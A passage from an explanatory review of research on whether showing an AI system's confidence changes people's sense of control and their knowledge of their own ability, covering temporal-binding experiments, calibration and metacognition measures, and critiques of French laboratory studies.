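# Effects of showing an AI system's confidence on people's sense of control and knowledge of their own ability

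## What do confidence displays, sense of control and metacognition mean?

A confidence display is a number, bar or phrase that an AI system uses to show how likely its answer is to be right. Suppose a person has to judge whether dots in an image are moving left or right, and the system shows "left, 80%" beside the image. The person looks again, weighs the 80% against their own impression and presses a key. One hopeful view is that seeing the 80% makes the person feel more in control of the shared decision and more aware of their own ability, since they can compare the system's confidence with their own.

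The idea that showing a system's confidence affects people's sense of control comes largely from French laboratory work on automation. *Leveraging human agency to improve confidence and acceptability in human-machine interactions* (2022) linked showing a system's confidence to a stronger sense of control in an obstacle-avoidance task. The idea that it affects people's knowledge of their own ability draws on separate research into how people use AI advice. The two bodies of work use different tasks and measures, so it matters what each term means.

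### Where the number comes from, and when to believe it

In the simplest case, the number comes from a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into fixed categories. It computes a probability for each category and gives the most probable one as its answer. *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard reading, in which a system that shows 80% for a label estimates a 0.8 probability that the label is correct. This estimate applies to a single input, whereas the system's reliability is the share of all cases in which it is right. A system that is right 90% of the time may still show 55% for a blurred image.

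Language models produce free text, so researchers have had to find other ways to measure a model's confidence. Steyvers and Peters (2025) describe several in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*. On a multiple-choice question, researchers can read off the probability that the model assigns to each option. On an open question, they can let the model write an answer, ask it separately whether that answer is true, and compare the probabilities it assigns to "true" and "false". They can also ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. Or they can ask the model to state its confidence, as a percentage or in a phrase such as "I'm not sure".

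The numbers these routes give are not interchangeable. Steyvers and Peters report that confidence computed from the model's internal probabilities tends to separate right answers from wrong ones better than confidence the model states in words. Stated percentages are also less precise than a 0–100 scale suggests. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six language models for their confidence on that scale, and the three most common values made up 78% to 92% of responses. The difference between a stated 85% and 87% therefore probably means little.

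In an experiment, the researchers can also set the confidence number themselves. *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control* (Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian, 2023) used a task similar to the one with the dots and displayed a confidence between 1 and 100. The researchers made the numbers fit both the difficulty of each trial and how often the system was right. Users of real products may not get numbers that fit this well.

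Calibration is the match between a system's stated confidence and the share of its answers that are correct. If a well-calibrated system shows 80% confidence on each of fifty images, about forty of its answers should be correct. If only thirty are correct, its accuracy is 60% and it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. A single wrong answer at 80% confidence doesn't show whether the system is well calibrated, since even a perfectly calibrated system gets a fifth of such cases wrong.

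Calibration depends on the task as well as the model, as tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol models show. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), the model's average confidence was within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested question-answering. When the model's stated confidence was 90% or more, it averaged about 98%, but the model was right about 82% of the time. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, gave the Ultra version 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics. Its average stated chance of resolving a conjecture was 62%, but it resolved about 10%. Someone who learned to trust the model's confidence on portraits would be badly misled on conjectures.

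### The sense of control and how researchers measure it

The sense of control, which psychologists call the sense of agency, is the feeling of causing and steering an action and its effects. Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian (2022), in *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, divide it into the senses of intending an action, starting it and controlling its course. A person can have one of these without the others. A driver who turns the wheel on ice may feel that they started the turn but not that they control where the car goes. When a machine picks the action, the person has little reason to feel that the intention was theirs, so Pagliari and colleagues concentrate on the feeling of control over the effects. They add that people can have this feeling without having any actual control.

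The obvious way to measure people's sense of control is to ask them about it. In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012) tested thirteen people on a flight simulator with four levels of autopilot. After each block of nine trials, participants rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre that avoided another aircraft. Direct ratings are easy to interpret, but people may give the answer they think the researcher wants, or infer from a good outcome that they must have been in charge. Vantrepotte and colleagues avoided ratings because reporting a feeling of control might also lead participants to call the system more acceptable.

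The indirect alternative is to measure temporal binding, which is people's tendency to judge the time between their voluntary action and what follows as shorter than it was. Researchers in this field take stronger binding as a sign of a stronger sense of control, although *Arousal, interindividual differences and temporal binding a psychophysiological study* cites evidence that the effect reflects causation rather than intention.

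In the 2023 experiment the participant pressed an arrow key, heard a neutral sound shortly afterwards, and then judged the gap by choosing 250, 750 or 1,250 milliseconds. The binding score is the perceived gap minus the actual gap. If the sound came after 750 milliseconds and the participant chose 250, the score is

250 − 750 = −500 milliseconds.

A single answer on such a coarse scale means little, so researchers average over many trials. For example, if a participant judges ten gaps of 750 milliseconds and answers 250 twice and 750 eight times, the average judgement is 650 and the score is −100. A more negative score means stronger binding.

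Some people underestimate every interval, whoever caused it, so a negative score is weak evidence by itself, and the difference between conditions matters more. The French experiments compare guided trials, which show the system's confidence on screen, with unguided trials, which don't. A participant who averaged −100 milliseconds in guided trials and −40 in unguided ones would show 60 milliseconds more binding with the display, which researchers would read as a stronger sense of control.

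### Metacognition, and two ways of getting oneself wrong

Metacognition is the monitoring and regulation of one's own thinking. Fleming (2023), in *Metacognition and Confidence*, gives the example of a student revising for an exam who wonders whether they know the material well enough. The student is monitoring their thinking when they wonder this, and regulating it if they go back to the books as a result. Experiments on AI advice usually measure monitoring by self-confidence, a person's stated probability or rating that their own answer is right.

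People can be too confident in their own answers on average, and they can also fail to tell their right answers from their wrong ones. Researchers need to distinguish these faults because fixing one may not fix the other. Suppose Ana and Ben each answer ten questions and get seven right. Ana reports 90% confidence every time, so with 70% accuracy she is overconfident by 20 points on average. Ben reports 90% on his seven right answers and 50% on his three wrong ones. His confidence averages 78%, so he is overconfident by 8 points.

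Metacognitive sensitivity is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its average level. One way to score it is by the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Seven right answers and three wrong ones make 21 pairs. Ben gave the right answer higher confidence in all 21, so he scores 1. Ana's pairs are all ties, so she scores 10.5 out of 21, or 0.5, which is chance level. This score is called the area under the type 2 ROC curve. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, recommend it over simple correlations because a general habit of reporting high or low confidence does not distort it.

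If Ana lowers her rating to 70% for every answer, her average confidence matches her accuracy and she is no longer overconfident, but her sensitivity is still 0.5. If she had time to check only three of her ten answers, her ratings would not help her choose which.

Average overconfidence can understate how far people's confidence is from their accuracy, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Ben is underconfident by 10 points on his right answers and overconfident by 50 points on his wrong ones. Computer scientists often use the expected calibration error instead. It groups answers by stated confidence, takes the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. For Ben that gives 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 50 = 22 points, slightly worse than Ana's original 20.

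| Ratings | Average overconfidence | Expected calibration error | Chance that a right answer got higher confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: 90% every time | 20 points | 20 points | 0.5 |
| Ben: 90% when right, 50% when wrong | 8 points | 22 points | 1 |
| Ana: 70% every time | 0 points | 0 points | 0.5 |

The same measures apply to machines. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) explains that poor calibration leads users to misread a confidence score, while zero sensitivity makes the score useless. The model that Khaitan and colleagues tested was very overconfident about the conjectures, but it tended to give higher chances to those it later resolved. A user would therefore still have learned something by ignoring the size of the chances and looking at how they ranked the conjectures.

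Sensitivity scores tend to rise when the task gets easier. Someone who is guessing blindly cannot tell their right answers from their wrong ones, because they are right only by luck. To correct for this, Fleming and Lau favour dividing meta-d′ by d′. d′ measures how well a person tells the two kinds of stimulus apart. Meta-d′ is the level of d′ that would produce the observed confidence ratings if the person used all the available evidence when judging their own answers. A ratio of 1 is ideal, and 0.7 means that 30% of the evidence behind the decision did not inform the confidence rating. The correction is imperfect. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) compared 17 measures on large existing datasets and found none that had every desirable property. Many depended strongly on task performance. An AI system that helps people get more answers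 right could therefore raise their sensitivity scores without making them any better at judging themselves.

Researchers cannot distinguish Ana's fault from Ben's by asking a single overall question, such as "How good were you at this, from 1 to 10?" Fleming and Lau point out that separating average overconfidence from sensitivity requires a confidence rating for every answer.

### The usual advice experiment

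Studies of AI advice commonly use a procedure called the judge-advisor system. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants read a profile of a person, made a binary prediction about them and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. They then saw the AI's prediction with an explanation, after which they predicted and rated their confidence again. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), participants followed the same order for personal finance decisions and were told they could keep or change their first choice.

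Researchers can see who switched by comparing each person's answers before and after the advice. Switching to the AI's answer when it is wrong counts as overreliance. When the answers are numbers, researchers can also measure how far a person moved. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) used a common index called the weight of advice, which is the fraction of the distance from the first answer to the recommendation that the person moved. A person who forecasts 100, sees a recommendation of 150 and settles on 120 has moved 20 of the 50 points, for a weight of 0.4.

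The second confidence rating is harder to interpret than the first because people give it after seeing the advice. They are then rating an answer that the AI helped to produce, so the rating is a poor guide to how they see their unaided ability. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by giving participants 40 tasks alone, then 40 with an AI, then another 40 alone. The 2023 French experiment used neither arrangement. In its guided trials, participants chose while the system's confidence was displayed, and they gave no earlier answer for comparison.

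### Feeling in control, knowing one's ability, holding the decision

Writers on AI and human agency often fail to distinguish these three outcomes, and readers can easily mistake a measure of one for a measure of another. In an experiment by Vantrepotte and colleagues, half the trials began with a message that the system would choose. Participants then had to press the arrow the system had marked and, as in the other trials, judge the gap between the press and the sound. A strong binding score in such a trial would suggest that participants felt in control even though they had no choice to make. They also rated their confidence in the system's performance in these trials, so these ratings gave no information about how well they knew their own.

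Direct ratings also capture only the agency people perceive, which is a proxy for the agency they have, as Adenuga and Dodge (2023) note of self-reports in *Conceptualizing the Relationship between AI Explanations and User Agency*. Their examples of illusory agency include the buttons at pedestrian crossings.

Holding the decision means having the authority to make it, which depends on whether the AI acts as an adviser, an equal partner or a decision-maker under human supervision. Even when the AI is an adviser, the person with formal authority may not be the one who decides in practice. Suppose the person watching the dots learns that they are poor at reading faint clouds, and from then on presses the arrow the system recommends whenever a cloud is faint. They know their own ability better than before and can still overrule the system, but its recommendation now determines their answer for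 every faint cloud.

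## Does showing confidence make people feel more in control?

Pagliari and colleagues tried showing people a system's confidence while working on a problem from aviation. A pilot who mostly supervises an autopilot can lose track of what the aircraft is doing and why, which engineers call the out-of-the-loop problem. Operators in this position are slower to notice faults and have more trouble deciding what to do when they have to take over. The researchers suggest that a weaker sense of control is part of the cause, since people pay less attention to events they don't feel they control. If they are right, a display that restored some of that feeling might also keep operators engaged.

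### What automation does to felt control

In the flight simulator that Berberian and colleagues used, participants watched their aircraft follow a set path until another aircraft got in the way. Avoiding it took three steps: choosing a new heading, setting it with a scroll wheel and pressing a button to engage it. At the lowest level of automation, the participant did all three. At the second level, the autopilot chose the heading, and at the third, it also set the wheel. At the highest level, the autopilot did everything while the participant watched. A message then showed whether the manoeuvre had worked, and participants estimated the time between the heading being engaged and the message appearing.

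Each step up in automation lowered participants' ratings of how much they had caused the manoeuvre. It also lengthened their estimates of the delay, which means binding weakened. The two measures were strongly correlated within each person, averaging −0.84. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because each person's correlation used only four points, one for each level of automation. At the shortest delay, 750 milliseconds, automation had no significant effect on the delay estimates.

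The fall in ratings is unsurprising, since participants caused less of the manoeuvre as automation rose. A comparison of three of the four levels is more informative. Participants pressed the button in the same way at all three, and the levels differed only in who had chosen and set the heading beforehand, but participants' sense of control still fell. The feeling therefore seems to depend partly on what happens before a person acts, which is also when a confidence display would appear.

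Other experiments have found that help from a machine can make people feel more in control. In *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action* (Wen, Yamashita and Asama, 2015), 17 students steered a moving dot into a square with the left and right keys. In half the trials, once the dot was roughly on course, the computer ignored any key press that would have turned the dot away from the square. The students had less actual control in these trials, but on average they rated their control higher.

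The help raised the ratings and got the dot to the square sooner when the delay between key press and turn was 400 or 700 milliseconds, but did neither when the delay was 100 milliseconds. Wen and colleagues suggest that people who cannot easily tell which press caused which turn judge their control by the result. If the dot reached the square quickly, they assume they steered it well. The researchers had not told the students about the help, which made it easy for them to take the credit. But in a similar experiment described by Pagliari and colleagues, participants felt more in control even though they knew a computer was assisting them.

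People can mistake only so much help for their own work. Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021) looked for this limit with a tracking task in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*. Sixty adults, thirty in each of two experiments, used a joystick to keep a cursor on the centre of a moving bar while the computer removed a fixed percentage of their error. At 90% automation, for example, a cursor that would have been 100 pixels off target appeared 10 pixels off. After each trial, participants rated their control from 1 to 7.

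In Ueda and colleagues' study, 33% automation was the only level at which participants felt significantly more in control than they did under manual control. Their ratings did not differ significantly from manual control at 66%, 80%, 85% or 90%, and were lower at 95% and 100%. The researchers conclude that felt control rose with automation and began to decline past 90%, but these comparisons support a weaker claim. They found no loss of felt control up to 90%, but that was not the level at which people felt most in control. Participants rated their performance higher than under manual control at every level of automation, even when they felt less in control. Ueda and colleagues suggest that, with nearly complete automation, the cursor's movements differed too much from what participants expected their own hands to produce.

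These results conflict less with the flight simulator results than they seem to. The people with the dot and the joystick kept steering towards their own goal, and the computer improved the result. In the simulator, the autopilot took over deciding what to do. People may therefore tolerate a good deal of correction as long as they are still acting and deciding.

More recent studies of other technologies have also found that assistance can reduce people's sense of control. In *Swarm UIs*, Jobert, Korghlou and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments on interfaces made up of many small robots, with nine levels of assistance. More assistance lowered users' sense of control, whether the task was easy or hard. In *Understanding and Supporting Formal Email Exchange by Answering AI-Generated Questions* (2025), people replied to emails with no AI, with an AI they prompted themselves, or with an AI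 that asked them questions to answer. They reported less control with the questions than in the other two conditions. Both AI conditions offered help with writing, so the loss seems to have come from the form of the help and not simply from having help.

Jobert and colleagues also found that the system's predictability affected the sense of control only with the least assistive techniques. One reason to expect confidence displays to work is that they make a system more predictable. If this finding carries over to them, they would help least when the machine does most of the work, which is when operators are most likely to have lost their sense of control.

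### Announcing the system's next action

A display can make a machine easier to follow, but it cannot give people back the steps the machine has taken over. *Agency modulates interactions with automation technologies* (Le Goff, Rey and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments with such a display in aircraft supervision. The system showed the operator what it was about to do. In the version that Pagliari and colleagues illustrate, the word "AVOID" appeared with an arrow, and a mark on a large circle showed the direction the system had selected.

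Le Goff and colleagues report that the messages improved performance and made people more willing to accept the system. Pagliari and colleagues add that the messages strengthened the sense of control. Berberian worked on both papers, so the second is not an independent check of the first.

The messages showed what the system intended to do, not how confident it was. An operator who sees "AVOID" and an arrow to the left knows what the system will do and can prepare for it, but cannot tell whether the system is almost certain or close to guessing. Someone who sees "left, 55%" knows which way the system leans and that it may well be wrong. The benefits that Le Goff and colleagues found could therefore come entirely from knowing the next action, so they are not evidence that a percentage would add anything.

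Later work by researchers connected with the French group also studied intentions. In *Sense of Agency in Human*, Le Bars, Houdoyer and colleagues (2023) simulated autonomous driving and varied how much the system explained. The indirect measure of control was highest when the system explained both its proximal and its distal intentions, roughly the immediate manoeuvre (such as moving into the right-hand lane) and the longer-term goal (such as leaving at the next exit). In *Aligning Minds and Machines*, a doctoral thesis on autonomous driving that Chambon co-supervised, Houdoyer (2026) concludes that automation and opacity can weaken the sense of control and that explanations can partly restore it by making the system's intentions clearer.

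### The experiment with confidence

The main evidence on confidence itself comes from the experiment in *Leveraging human agency to improve confidence and acceptability in human-machine interactions*. Participants saw a cloud of dots drifting left or right among other dots that moved at random. They had to judge the cloud's direction and avoid it by pressing the left or right arrow key. An assistance system also judged each cloud's direction.

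The researchers varied two things. In free trials participants chose the arrow, and in forced trials they had to press the one that the system had chosen. The system's confidence was also either on screen or hidden. When it was on screen, participants saw a number between 0 and 100 for each of the two options, so they might see 80 for left and 20 for right. Combining the two gives four kinds of trial:

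| | Confidence hidden | Confidence shown |
|---|---|---|
| **Free choice** | The person decides from the dots alone | The person decides from the dots and the system's confidence in left and right |
| **Forced choice** | The person presses the arrow the system chose | The person presses the arrow the system chose and sees its confidence in left and right |

The researchers measured the sense of control directly, by asking participants about it, and indirectly, through temporal binding. They also asked participants how much control they had used, meaning how much mental effort they had put into the task. This can differ from felt control, though the two are easy to confuse. For example, a driver on an empty motorway may feel fully in control with very little effort. Participants also rated their confidence in the decision and how acceptable they found the system.

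When the system showed its confidence, participants felt more in control, were more confident in the decision, performed better and viewed the system more favourably. They also reported using less control, as the researchers had expected. On its face, this result supports the hopeful view, because people felt more in control while working less hard.

The effect was probably modest. When Vantrepotte and colleagues planned their 2023 follow-up, they used the earlier experiment to choose the effect size they wanted to be able to detect, an average of d = 0.4. This statistic is the difference between two conditions divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. If binding scores had a standard deviation of 50 milliseconds, for example, an effect of 0.4 would be a difference of 20 milliseconds. Because 0.4 is an average, the display's effect on felt control in particular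 may have been larger or smaller.

A bigger problem is that, in free trials, hiding the system's confidence also hid its recommendation. A participant who saw 80 for left and 20 for right learned what the system recommended as well as how sure it was. The experiment therefore compared confidence plus a recommendation with no help, and an arrow pointing left might have raised participants' sense of control just as much. Testing this would require additional free trials that showed the recommendation without the numbers.

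Forced trials do not have this problem. Participants had to know which arrow to press, so they saw the system's choice whether or not they saw its confidence. Any difference between forced trials with and without the confidence display must come from the display. But participants had no decision to make in these trials, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of confidence for people who are free to reject the advice, as most users of a confidence display would be.

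In forced trials, participants had a stronger sense of control when the system chose for them, even though they had no more say in the outcome, which is also a reason for caution. Berberian and colleagues had found the reverse in the flight simulator. The result also fits poorly with other work that Pagliari and colleagues review, in which people felt more control when they had more options and less when they acted under orders. The researchers interpret the result as a sign that the system spared participants the mental work of deciding. Participants also performed better with this help, and the experiment by Wen and colleagues suggests that better performance can by itself strengthen the sense of control.

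The rise in decision confidence does not show that the display made people better judges of their own ability. Suppose a participant is right 75% of the time without the display and 80% with it, while their average confidence rises from 75% to 90%. They have gone from perfectly calibrated on average to overconfident by 10 percentage points. To show better self-knowledge, researchers would need evidence of better calibration or metacognitive sensitivity, ideally on answers that participants gave without the system's help.

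### Why might a confidence display strengthen the sense of control?

The French group has offered several explanations, which could all be true. They lead to different predictions, but the 2022 experiment can tell only some of the explanations apart.

Showing confidence could make people feel more in control by making the system predictable. According to a widely held account of the sense of control, the brain predicts the effect of an action, and people feel they caused the effect when the prediction closely matches what happens. Using this account, Pagliari and colleagues explain that announcing a system's intentions helps because it lets the operator form a prediction.

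This explanation works less well for confidence in the dot task. In forced trials, participants already knew what the system had chosen, so the numbers did not make its choice more predictable, though they did help participants predict whether it was right. But the binding measure concerns the gap between the key press and a neutral sound, and the system's confidence carried no information about that sound. If the display strengthened binding by making things predictable, it must have done so by giving participants a general feeling of knowing what was going on, rather than by helping them predict the sound.

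Another explanation is that the display makes the choice easier. A person facing a faint cloud may hesitate between left and right, and seeing 80 beside one of them can end the hesitation. There is good evidence that ease of choice affects the sense of control. *Investigating the Prospective Sense of Agency* reports three experiments that made choosing an action harder, by making the stimulus harder to process, making the stimulus ambiguous or creating a conflict between responses. In all three, participants judged that they had less control.

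Comparing free and forced trials can test this explanation. Participants in forced trials had nothing to choose, so the display could not make choosing easier. If the display strengthened the sense of control only in free trials, that would fit this explanation well, although the hidden advice could also be the cause. If it strengthened the sense of control equally in both kinds of trial, the effect must have had another cause.

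In their later work, Vantrepotte and colleagues favour the explanation that people use the system's confidence to decide how hard to concentrate. Someone who sees 95 for left and 5 for right can relax a little, while someone who sees 55 and 45 knows that the case is difficult and that their own judgement may matter. On this view, people feel more in control because they can match their effort to what the task requires.

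The evidence on how effort affects the sense of control is mixed. Participants reported using less control when they could see the system's confidence, which fits the idea that the display saved them effort. But harder trials led them to report both using more control and feeling more in control. The researchers had not expected this and took it as a sign that effort strengthens the sense of control. Effort alone can't explain the findings, though, because the display strengthened the sense of control even though participants reported using less control.

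The group can answer that effort should be judged by whether it fits the task, not by its amount. A fall in average reported effort cannot show whether it fits, because people who simply relied on the system would also report less effort. Researchers would have to check whether effort fell when the system displayed high confidence and stayed up when it displayed low confidence. Vantrepotte and colleagues suggest tracking people's eyes during the task, which would avoid relying on self-reported effort.

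Pagliari and colleagues add that the display also shows the system's confidence in the option it rejected, for example 80 for left and 20 for right when it chooses left. They compare this with counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have to change for a system to reach a different decision. Seeing the alternative may help people understand a choice and give them grounds to challenge it.

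The dot task can't test this idea because it had only two options. If the two numbers always add up to 100, anyone who sees 80 for left can work out the 20 for right. With four options, showing the other numbers would add information, because a system that is 40% confident in its first choice might be 35% confident in its second or might have spread the remaining 60% evenly. Pagliari and colleagues propose varying the number of alternatives shown, since too many might make things worse.

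A simpler explanation than any of these four is that the display helped people get more answers right, and doing well made them feel in control. In *Feedback of action outcome retrospectively influences sense of agency* (Oishi, Tanaka and Watanabe, 2018), participants moved a dot to a target that switched unpredictably between white and blue. They succeeded if the target was white when the dot arrived and failed if it was blue. Participants reported more control over the dot after a success, even though the steering was almost identical in both cases.

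The timing of feedback limits how far this applies to the French experiments. In the 2023 version of the dot task, participants judged the gap between key press and sound before they learned whether they had been right, so the result of a trial could not affect its binding score. However, a participant who sees 95 beside the arrow they are about to press has good reason to expect success, and that expectation may be enough to affect the score. Researchers could rule this out by comparing trials with and without the display, matched for participants' accuracy and their confidence of being right.

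### From feeling in control to accepting the system

Pagliari and colleagues build on these findings to suggest, more broadly, that explaining a system's decisions, for example by stating its confidence, makes users more willing to accept the system because it makes them feel more in control. If this is right, designers could choose between explanations by comparing how much control users feel with each. An accurate explanation that left users feeling they had no control would do little to win their acceptance.

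The 2022 experiment supports parts of this chain. When participants could see the system's confidence, they felt more in control and found the system more acceptable. It is much harder to show that they accepted the system because they felt in control. The researchers decided who saw the display and when, so they can attribute differences between those trials to the display, but they did not separately vary how much control people felt. If the display helped people avoid more clouds, that could have made them feel in control and like the system, without either feeling causing the other. The 2023 follow-up gives some reason to doubt that feeling in control led to acceptance, since participants found the most reliable system the most acceptable but showed the strongest binding with the least reliable one.

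If the proposal is right, a designer who wants people to accept a system might also be tempted to increase their feeling of control without giving them more actual control. Nakashima and Kumada (2022), in *Task-irrelevant object response to action enhances the sense of agency*, found a very simple way to do this. They asked 24 people to press a key to stop a moving circle near a goal, and told them that in some trials the circle would stop automatically whatever they did. It did so in 90 of every 105 trials. In half of these automatic trials, the circle flashed white when the participant pressed the key.

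Participants rated their control over the stop at 6.08 out of 10 with the flash and 5.82 without it, even though the flash did not affect where the circle stopped and gave them no information about the automatic system. Flashes at random moments lowered the rating from 5.91 to 5.54, so the increase was not just a response to a brighter screen. In a second experiment, a flash from a different object did not raise the ratings even when the key press triggered it, so the circle itself had to react to the press for ratings to rise.

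Pagliari and colleagues say that illusions of control may keep operators engaged, but that designers must weigh this possible benefit against the ethical problems. They also warn that explanation can come close to manipulation, and that an explanation should not be convincing-looking information that leads operators to accept a system's proposals without discussion. A confidence display can be misused in the same way. Someone who sees "left, 95%" may feel well informed and in charge even if the system is not right 95% of the time when it shows that number.

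## Does the feeling of control hold when the system is unreliable?

People most need control over a shared decision when the system is often wrong, because they have to notice and overrule its errors. In 2023, Vantrepotte and colleagues gave participants three assistance systems of different reliability. Temporal binding, their only measure of the sense of control, was strongest with the least reliable system, and reliability made a difference only when the system showed its confidence. This suggests that participants who saw the system's confidence felt more in control when it was less reliable, but psychologists dispute what temporal binding measures.

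### Three systems of different reliability

The researchers recruited 40 people and excluded six whose time estimates had little to do with the actual gaps between key press and sound, leaving 34. Participants again had to avoid a drifting cloud of dots, this time over 432 trials. Beforehand, the researchers had found clouds that each person could read easily and others they could hardly read at all. Participants were right about 100% of the time on the easy clouds and 55% on the hard ones, which is close to guessing.

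The least reliable system did worse than the participants on average, the middle one did about as well, and the most reliable one did better. Participants worked with each system for 144 trials. Half of all trials were guided, and in half the system chose the arrow. Each trial ended with a green tick or red cross showing whether the choice was right, so participants could learn how good each system was.

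The displayed confidence matched each system's reliability, so the worst system presumably showed lower numbers than the others. A display such as "left, 55%" warns people that the system may often be wrong. The experiment did not include a system that was wrong just as often but showed high confidence, such as "left, 95%", and so gave people no warning.

### What the display did for accuracy, confidence and acceptance

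When participants were free to choose, they were right in 82.2% of guided trials and 78.8% of unguided ones. The display made a statistically significant difference to accuracy only with the most reliable system, the only one that was better at the task than the participants. Showing the worst system's confidence did not significantly lower accuracy, which suggests that participants did not simply follow it.

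Participants rated their confidence that they had avoided the cloud at 5.70 out of 8 in guided trials and 5.57 in unguided ones. This difference is statistically significant but small, and it does not show that people knew their own ability better. The averages include trials in which the system chose and participants rated its performance. An 8-point rating also can't be compared directly with a percentage of right answers, so the averages can't show whether calibration improved. Researchers could still use the public data from Vantrepotte and colleagues to check metacognitive sensitivity in the free trials, by testing whether participants gave higher ratings when they were right.

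The display seems to have helped people tell the systems apart. When the system chose, participants rated how far they agreed with its choice. In guided trials, their agreement rose with each step up in reliability, for both easy and hard clouds. In unguided trials with hard clouds, it differed significantly only between the least and most reliable systems. The clearer differences in guided trials may be partly because people agree more readily with a choice that has a high number beside it.

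Participants also found the systems somewhat more acceptable when the systems showed their confidence. Average satisfaction was 59.6 with the confidence display and 55.3 without it, and average usefulness was 58.8 and 54.0. Reliability had a much larger effect, with satisfaction rising from 38.7 for the worst system to 74.1 for the best, and usefulness from 45.1 to 67.0. (The satisfaction score given for the middle system, 38.69, is probably a misprint, since the other averages imply about 60.) The display raised satisfaction significantly only with the worst system. People may have liked being warned, even though the display did not improve the system's answers.

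### Binding was strongest with the worst system

In their abstract, Vantrepotte and colleagues report a stronger sense of control with the system that showed its confidence, but their results section contains no significant overall effect of the display on binding. They found interactions instead, in which the display's effect depended on how reliable the system was and who chose the arrow.

The researchers give only some of the averages behind these interactions, but simple arithmetic supplies most of the rest, assuming equal numbers of trials in each condition. With the worst system, for example, binding averaged −158.98 milliseconds over all trials and −183.62 in guided trials. If half the trials were guided, the unguided average must be

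2 × (−158.98) − (−183.62) = −134.34 milliseconds.

All averages in the table are in milliseconds, and more negative numbers mean stronger binding. Those marked with an asterisk are reported in the paper, and the others are reconstructions.

| | Confidence shown | Confidence hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Least reliable system | −184* | −134 |
| Middle system | −146 | −147 |
| Most reliable system | −121* | −134 |
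| Person chose the arrow | −153 | −121* |
| System chose the arrow | −147 | −156* |
| All trials | −150 | −138 |

With the worst system, the display strengthened binding by about 50 milliseconds. It made practically no difference with the middle system, and with the best system binding was about 13 milliseconds weaker when the display was shown. Across the three systems, binding was on average 12 milliseconds stronger with the display, a difference too small to distinguish from chance in an experiment with 34 people.

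The 50-millisecond figure is uncertain. The researchers showed that binding differed between the worst and best systems in guided trials, but they report no test comparing guided with unguided trials for any single system. Their analysis also tested 15 main effects and interactions, and chance could easily produce one result like the p-value of 0.034 for the interaction between display and reliability. The researchers had predicted this interaction, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

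When the system's confidence was hidden, the worst and best systems produced the same binding. This result is more informative in the forced trials, because participants still had to carry out the system's choices and saw how they turned out. In the free trials, unguided participants saw nothing from the system, so its reliability could hardly matter.

The pattern is also evidence against one explanation of the 2022 results, that a display makes people feel in control by helping them do well. In the 2023 results, the display strengthened binding most with the system that did not significantly improve accuracy, and it did not strengthen binding with the system that significantly improved accuracy.

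With the system's confidence hidden, binding was 35 milliseconds stronger when the system chose the arrow than when the person did. This is strange because, if binding measures the sense of control, people felt more in control when the system chose for them. With confidence shown, the difference was no longer significant.

Most of that change came from the free trials, in which binding went from −121 to −153 milliseconds. But in those trials, as in 2022, the display also revealed the system's recommendation, which alone could have made the difference. In forced trials, the display added only the confidence numbers, and binding was slightly weaker with it. This comparison best isolates the effect of the numbers, and it gives no sign that they strengthened the sense of control.

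### Does binding reflect effort?

Vantrepotte and colleagues interpret binding as a sign of how much mental effort people put into staying in control. On their account, people use the system's confidence to regulate this effort. When the system doesn't show its confidence, people find it harder to tell when they need to concentrate, so the system's reliability has no effect on binding. As the researchers had predicted, binding was stronger with less reliable systems.

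They use the same idea to explain why participants liked the best system most but showed the weakest binding with it. In their discussion, they suggest that binding reflects the effort people believe they should invest, and that acceptability is more directly related to the control they feel. This removes the contradiction but undermines the main finding. If binding measures effort, the stronger binding with the worst system shows that people worked harder, not that they felt more in control. If acceptability is the better guide to felt control, people felt least in control with the worst system, which is the reverse of the main finding.

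Some of the results are also hard to explain by effort. Hard clouds should take more effort than easy ones, but difficulty had no significant overall effect on binding. With the worst system, binding was −161 milliseconds for easy clouds and −157 for hard ones; with the best, it was −124 and −131. Pressing a marked arrow should also take less effort than working out the answer alone, though both require watching the cloud. Yet in unguided trials, binding was stronger when the arrow was marked.

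Unlike in 2022, the researchers did not ask participants how much effort they had made. Response times, which other studies have linked to mental effort, did vary with the system's reliability. But the researchers urge caution about this result because they had not asked participants to respond as quickly as possible. The binding scores cannot serve as evidence of effort, because effort is the proposed explanation for them.

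Participants were more confident when they chose (5.87 out of 8) than when the system did (5.41), which adds to the puzzle. Vantrepotte and colleagues argue that confidence is an estimate of the chance of being right, whereas the sense of control reflects causal responsibility for the outcome. The two are different, but the distinction does not explain why people would feel more responsible for a choice the system made for them.

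Alternatively, binding may not track felt control. Kong (2026), in *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency*, lists other things that may produce binding, including causality, predictability, the combining of bodily sensations with other signals, and spatial attention. A confidence display could plausibly affect some of these. For instance, looking at and thinking about two numbers on the screen just before pressing a key might change how people judge the time that follows, and the experiment cannot rule this out.

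### Does temporal binding measure felt control?

If binding and direct ratings capture the same feeling, people with stronger binding should tend to report more control. Dewey and Knoblich (2014), in *Do Implicit and Explicit Measures of the Sense of Agency Measure the Same Thing?*, tested this with 78 people in Budapest. In some blocks, participants pressed a key and heard a tone 200, 400 or 1,200 milliseconds later. In others, the computer played two tones. In both, participants then held down the space bar for as long as the gap had seemed to last. After each block with key presses, they rated from 1 to 9 how confident they were that their presses had produced the tones.

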